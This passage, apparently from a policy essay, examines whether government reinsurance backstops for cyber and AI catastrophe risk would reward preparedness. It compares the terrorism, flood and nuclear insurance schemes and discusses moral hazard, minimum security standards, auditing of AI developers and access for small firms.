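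Price-Anderson is a precedent for setting up a government backstop with little evidence about the risk. Congress passed it when commercial nuclear power had almost no record of accidents, and the federal share fell as private insurers offered more coverage. Trout wants an AI scheme to have an expiry date or to shift more of the risk to private companies over time. But renewal can become routine, as Congress has extended Price-Anderson's authority to cover new reactors five times, most recently by 40 years, to 2065.

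CSIS also argues that if AI proves insurable, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing". The government would make no payments in that case, but as with the terrorism programme, it would still carry a risk that a private reinsurer would charge for.

### Losses that no payment can repair

Some AI disasters could cause losses greater than a government can pay. Trout and colleagues estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic caused direct health losses of more than $10tn in the United States, about a third of a year's national output. If someone used AI to start a pandemic on that scale, private insurance and the developers' pool in the example would cover about 0.2% of the loss. The state would owe the rest, largely to its own taxpayers.

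Human extinction would leave nobody to pay claims or receive payment. Trout acknowledges that governments could no more cover such a loss than companies could, but argues that the fee could still discourage dangerous projects because developers would pay it before training a model. For these risks the scheme would work as a tax, whose size would depend on experts' guesses about an unprecedented event and on the value an agency put on human survival.

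The law professor Gabriel Weil, who later joined Trout's 2026 report as a co-author, would instead have courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse. A developer would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe that could leave no court to order payment. Trout objects that the penalties might be unconstitutional, that suitable smaller accidents might be hard to find, and that juries' estimates of what might have happened would vary widely. The last objection also applies to the expert survey, though a yearly survey would at least give developers one published estimate before they trained a model. Courts could impose Weil's extra damages only after an accident, and the first serious one might be irreparable.

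## Would a backstop reward preparedness? The schemes compared

A backstop can raise or lower how much a firm gains by protecting itself, depending on how the scheme sets its prices and who would bear the loss without it.

Suppose a manufacturer has a 2% chance each year of a cyber attack that would cost it $300m. For $2m a year it can divide its network into sealed sections, so that malware in one office cannot reach the factories. This cuts the chance to 1% and the expected loss by $3m a year. If the manufacturer bears the whole loss, dividing the network saves it an average of $1m a year, so it does so.

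Now suppose state-backed insurance pays 80% of the loss, at a premium that is the same with or without the control. The manufacturer saves only $0.6m a year, so it does not spend the $2m. The other $2.4m of the saving goes to the scheme. If the scheme cuts the premium by that amount, the manufacturer again saves $3m and buys the control. Any discount above $1.4m would be enough.

| Who bears the $300m loss | Firm's yearly saving from the control | Does it spend the $2m? |
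|---|---|---|
| The firm bears all of it | $3m | Yes |
| Insurance pays 80%, at a flat premium | $0.6m | No |
| Insurance pays 80%, and the control cuts the premium by $2.4m | $3m | Yes |
| No insurance, but the firm expects the government to pay half | $1.5m | No |
| No insurance, and the firm has only $100m to lose | $1m | No |

The last two firms skip the control even though no backstop exists. The firm with $100m to lose would go bankrupt and leave other people with the remaining $200m of damage. If the law made that firm insure the full $300m, and the insurer cut the premium by $3m for the control, the firm would buy the control.

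Critics are right that a backstop with flat prices would make firms careless, but they should compare it with what would happen without a backstop, which may be a government rescue. In *Building a Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Harder Than It Sounds*, Schneier and Wolff (2024) think it safe to assume that the American government would help pay for a sufficiently catastrophic attack, such as one that caused a nationwide power failure, with or without a formal scheme.

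### The insurer in between

State reinsurance affects a firm's behaviour only through its insurer, because the state has no contract with the firm. In the example, the insurer owes $240m after the attack. If the backstop reimburses $160m of that and charges the insurer nothing extra for a careless client, the control saves the insurer only $0.8m a year, so it can offer a discount of at most $0.8m. Together with the manufacturer's own $0.6m benefit, that makes $1.4m, which is too little to persuade the manufacturer to buy the control.

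FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025) replies that, long before any catastrophe, routine claims would bankrupt an insurer that accepted badly protected clients in the hope of a bailout. Software updates, divided networks and reliable backups helped firms through NotPetya, and they also help against everyday ransom attacks.

The reply is sound for controls that work against both ordinary attacks and those that reach the backstop. If half the benefit of the manufacturer's control comes from ordinary attacks, the insurer saves $1.6m and can offer a large enough discount. But some precautions, such as paying for a second cloud provider, matter mainly in a shared failure, so routine claims give insurers little reason to reward them.

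Woods (2023), in *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature*, worries instead that a backstop would weaken security requirements by increasing competition between insurers. It would free up reinsurers' capital and so increase the supply of cover. If one insurer asks an applicant 50 security questions and another asks 25, the applicant may go to the second, so the first cuts its own list. During the ransomware wave that may have peaked in 2021, some insurers paid out more in claims than they collected in premiums. Several cut back or left the market, and those that stayed could demand better security. By late 2022 insurers were returning and the pressure on clients to improve security was easing.

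Cyber rates have fallen for four years without any backstop, so insurers already have limited power to make demands of clients. More capital would weaken that power further if insurers used it to accept worse clients, but could strengthen it if they used it to offer higher limits to clients they already check, because a larger policy justifies a closer inspection. A scheme could favour the second use by reimbursing only losses above a high threshold. FDD suggests a trigger of a single incident whose claims reach half of a year's cyber premiums. With North American premiums at $10.7bn, the trigger would be about $5.4bn, several times the highest estimate of insurers' worldwide losses from the CrowdStrike failure.

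### Do cyber insurers make their clients safer?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, expecting insurers to find out which precautions worked and reward them with discounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that insurers never did so. Most insurers set prices by a client's revenue and industry, and learn about its security from long questionnaires. A client can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. If the answers hardly affect the premium, the discount in the worked example is close to zero.

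They expect the same outcome for AI insurance, because AI systems are even harder to assess and data on past losses goes out of date quickly. They conclude that only rules imposed before any harm occurs will change how developers behave.

Their case is a history of the market and does not compare insured firms with uninsured ones. They also cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. This suggests a role for insurers, who could ask applicants whether they have such controls. But the 97% figure would be much weaker evidence that the controls matter if most companies without a breach also lacked them.

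Survey evidence is mixed on whether insurance leads companies to improve their security. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies had increased their security spending in order to apply for cover. Woods cites a survey by RIMS, an association of corporate risk managers, in which 59% said their policies required no controls beyond those they already had. Both findings can be true, since a firm that upgrades before applying will already have the controls its policy requires. Neither survey shows whether the spending prevented any losses.

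Marsh's *MythBusters* comes closer to a test. The broker and the University of St. Gallen used more than ten years of data to compare clients that bought cyber insurance with similar ones that never did, before and after the purchase. All had revenue under $1bn, and the comparison allowed for size, industry, location and year. They found no evidence that buying cover increased the chance of a ransomware attack.

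The study was designed to test whether insurance attracts attackers, but its results are also relevant to moral hazard. Attacks should have increased if cover had made these firms much more careless, and fallen if insurers had made them much safer. The study detected neither change, so either the effects were small, they offset each other, or there was too little data to detect them. The researchers have not yet studied how severe the attacks were, which matters more for a backstop.

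According to Insurance Business' *Insurers continue to boost cybersecurity oversight and investment*, the number of claims insurers received held steady in the first half of 2025, while the severity of claims fell by more than half and the number of large losses fell by about 30%. The article attributes this to better security and faster responses at larger insured companies. That may be right, but half a year of claims without a comparison group is not enough to separate the effect of clients' precautions from that of changes in attackers' behavior.

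To judge whether a particular security requirement works, insurers would have to match each claim with the controls the client had in place. FDD says that insurers and brokers are only beginning to do this. The evidence for multi-factor authentication therefore comes from outside insurance. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied Microsoft business accounts with suspicious activity and found that multi-factor authentication made them much more secure. Authentication apps worked better than text messages. All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes one of those apps. They measured break-ins to accounts rather than financial losses.

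Insurers may do more good after an attack than before it. *Insurance and enterprise*, based on interviews with people in the industry, explains that strict entry requirements make policies harder to sell, so insurers have also tried to limit losses after an attack. Speed can matter a great deal. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* notes that the American bank Capital One detected a breach after 12 days, compared with an average of 297, thanks to a programme for reporting security flaws. The paper also warns that a firm may do less to prevent attacks if it knows its insurer will pay for both the response and the damage.

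The help insurers provide after an attack is least dependable in a catastrophe. They hire outside investigators and technicians for their clients, and there may not be enough of these specialists if thousands of clients call in the same week.

### Trout's account of when insurance reduces harm

In Trout's 2025 article, the effect of insurance depends on how much care firms would take without it. If they would already take about the right amount, cover can only weaken their incentives. Insurance can help if firms would otherwise be too careless. They may be unable to pay for the harm they could cause, like the $100m firm in the example, or they may expect a rescue. Competition can also push them to release products too early, and founders may be overconfident.

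An insurer must then have enough at stake to act. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100m get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution, but it appears to have reduced harm from rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

Monitoring can also work on a small scale. In an American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. By contrast, Trout expects the most moral hazard from national compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate. The American oil spill fund, for instance, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, however careful the oil company is. A cyber backstop paid for by a uniform levy on policies would have the same weakness.

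The best example of success in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American plants. Their contribution is hard to verify because a federal regulator also oversees every plant. The insurers' forecasts are better evidence of their skill. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years.

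Most cyber insurance differs from this because its policies are smaller and far more numerous, and attackers change their methods. The leading AI developers are a closer match because there are few of them and each could cause an enormous loss. Trout would make them insure specific catastrophes for at least about $2bn each, and would not let them use an insurer that covers only its own parent company. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own.

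The market cannot yet supply such policies. Insurers told Trout they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300m policy would cost $18m to $30m a year. Trout expects too few insurers to offer limits much above $500m. A mutual could fill the gap, and its members would have good reason to monitor one another. But they might also set rules that favor themselves and keep out new competitors, so a regulator would have to approve those rules.

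Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about pricing but draws a different conclusion. Cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously, and they now agree on requiring some controls, including multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium that rises with the size of a developer's business would discourage reckless expansion, but it would reward the developer for doing less, not for preparing better. Two developers of the same size would pay the same premium, even if only one had tested its model properly.

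### The five schemes side by side

Together, the terrorism, flood and nuclear schemes used most of the available ways to charge for state support, though none dealt with exactly the same problem as cyber insurance.

| | US terrorism programme | Pool Re | US flood programme | Flood Re | US nuclear scheme, large reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in advance | None | Premium based on each insurer's portfolio | Moving towards each property's own risk | Fixed by tax band, plus a levy on insurers | Premium for private cover; nothing for the shared pool |
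| Loss private insurers keep | 20% of premiums in covered lines, then a fifth of the rest | A retention for each insurer, £536m in total | None | None, once they pass the risk on | Up to $500m a site |
| Security conditions | None | None; has offered discounts | Building rules that towns enforce | None; newer homes cannot join | Federal safety rules and insurers' inspections |
| Trigger | Certified terrorism, over $200m a year | Certified terrorism, above the retention | A flood claim | A flood claim | Claims above the private cover |
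| Recovery of costs | Surcharge on policies after an attack | Premiums, a fund, then a Treasury loan | Premiums and federal loans, some of them cancelled | Premiums and the levy | Charges on all reactor owners after an accident |
| Expiry | 2027, with renewal bills to 2034 | No fixed date | Repeated short renewals | 2039 | 2065 for new reactors |
| Observed behaviour | Cover returned; effect on precautions unknown | Most small firms go without; little sign that discounts changed precautions | Cheap cover drew people to risky places; building rules cut damage | Few flooded households use the offer of free protection | Fewer incidents, but regulation may explain it |

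Only the American flood programme has good measurements of how behaviour changed, and the results are mixed. The two British schemes suggest that a small reward, or even free work, may not get people to act.

A charge collected after a catastrophe can also fail to reward preparedness. FDD favours reinsurance that the industry repays through a surcharge on cyber policies after a catastrophe, so that taxpayers lose almost nothing. But if the surcharge is uniform, a firm that survived because of its backups pays as much as one that had none. Woods points out that the terrorism surcharge spreads the cost of urban risk to suburban and rural owners. A cyber surcharge would similarly make careful firms pay for some of the losses of careless ones. A fee paid in advance avoids this only if it varies with the risk. Flood Re's does not, and Pool Re's varies by insurer but not necessarily by client.

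Nuclear owners also pay after an accident, but one at somebody else's reactor could cost them up to $158m for each large reactor they own. This gives them a reason to care how other owners operate. That incentive is plausible for 95 reactors whose owners know one another, but a small business such as a bakery has no way to supervise the other members of a cyber pool.

### Minimum security standards

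A state scheme could refuse to reimburse losses at firms without basic security controls. Like GAO, Schneier and Wolff favour this in principle, but they find little evidence about which controls work and how much each reduces losses. Companies fear that a candid report on an attack will help someone sue them, so some do not write down what they find. Schneier and Wolff would therefore collect data before designing a backstop.

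FDD opposes security requirements even in a finished scheme. It argues that an insurer that thinks multi-factor authentication is less effective than people believe should be free to sell cover without requiring it and see whether it makes money. A government rule would prevent this, and strict rules could drive insurers out of the scheme.

The objection is strong against a long official checklist but weak against a short one. Insurers already agree on multi-factor authentication, so requiring it would prevent little experimentation. They could still set their own prices for any security measures beyond the minimum.

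Choosing a minimum that reduces correlated losses is harder. Woods writes that basic precautions could have prevented NotPetya infections. But the attackers entered Merck's network through a trusted supplier's updates, so a second login check would not have stopped that first step. Divided networks and offline backups would have done more to limit the damage. A rule against installing every update at once would help against a faulty file like CrowdStrike's, but it could be dangerous in an emergency like PHP's, when firms needed to install the fix quickly.

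For AI systems, Trout and colleagues recommend technical standards, accredited outside auditors, and regular tests in which specialists try to make a system misbehave. Insurers would use the test results in place of the loss records they lack. These measures could identify a customer's badly built AI agent, but they would not protect an insurer from a fault in the foundation model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers for now. If a backstop covers those failures, its conditions must apply to developers as well as their customers.

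### Who would check?

A client's promise to keep backups gives little assurance if nobody tests them. Insurers can scan a client's systems from outside, but a scan will not show whether the client can restore its data. FDD adds that when a client files a claim, insurers rarely check whether it kept its promises, perhaps because they fear losing customers or lawsuits.

Inspecting every client each year may be too expensive. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) analyses when an insurer should check clients who may exaggerate their security to get a lower price. For information firms, it uses a median data-breach loss of $170,000 and a yearly frequency of 0.015, which multiply to about $2,550 a year. The true average is probably higher, because a few breaches cost far more than the median, but a thorough yearly inspection could still cost more than it saves. An insurer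 that inspected only after a claim would visit about 15 firms in every 1,000 each year.

That works for scattered breaches, but after a catastrophe insurers would face thousands of inspections at once, and refusing to pay would hurt firms that needed the money to survive. The state could instead require insurers to pay valid claims promptly, then reimburse a smaller share to insurers that hadn't made reasonable checks beforehand. The penalty would fall on the insurer, which could have prevented the problem and can better afford the cost. FDD dislikes varying the state's share according to how insurers choose clients, because this adds complexity and replaces insurers' judgement with the government's. Limiting the checks to two or three controls would partly solve that problem.

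An auditor of AI developers would need much more access than a cyber insurer gets from a scan. The auditor would have to know how a developer tests new versions, whether it releases them in stages and how quickly it can withdraw them. California now requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government, so auditors can compare the companies' practices with their reports. Developers should not be able to choose a lenient auditor. An insurer's own auditor has a reason to be strict if the insurer will bear part of the loss, but a backstop with a low retention would weaken that reason.

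A risk-based fee needs similar information but not a precise score for every firm. The state could charge insurers according to how much they would owe if each large cloud or AI provider failed, with a discount for clients that had tested a way to keep working without that provider. Insurers already need those totals to manage accumulation. For firms of moderate size, this information would be easier to verify than a judgement about overall security. AI developers are few enough for the state to set a separate fee for each, as Trout proposed for training runs.

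### Would small firms be shut out?

Pain and Romanosky estimate that around 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, and that the share is much lower among the smallest. A backstop that only reinsures policies would do nothing for firms without insurance, and expensive conditions on coverage would keep them from buying it even if premiums fell. Firms that do buy insurance do not always benefit from the free help insurers offer. In one survey, about a third of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their policies.

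Small firms could meet a short standard through the companies that run their technology. Meyer and colleagues want multi-factor authentication turned on by default for business accounts. An email provider that did this could confirm it for thousands of customers, and nobody would have to inspect each business. Pain and Romanosky also describe insurers that sell cover together with IT services. This arrangement would let one inspection of the service company count for all its clients.

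Those service companies are themselves a source of correlated losses. Pain and Romanosky report that 23.3% of cyber incidents in 2024 came through outside technology companies, up from 10.9% in 2020. Inspecting them would therefore serve both purposes, but approving them could steer even more small firms towards the same few suppliers.

Trout warns that if the law lets AI companies insure themselves, the largest will do so and leave smaller competitors with very expensive cover or none. Limiting compulsory catastrophe insurance to developers of the most advanced models would spare most small companies. For smaller developers that do build such models, Trout suggests scaling the required cover to their level of activity. But a small company can release a model that causes a very large loss, so requiring less cover would leave more of that loss to the state or the victims.
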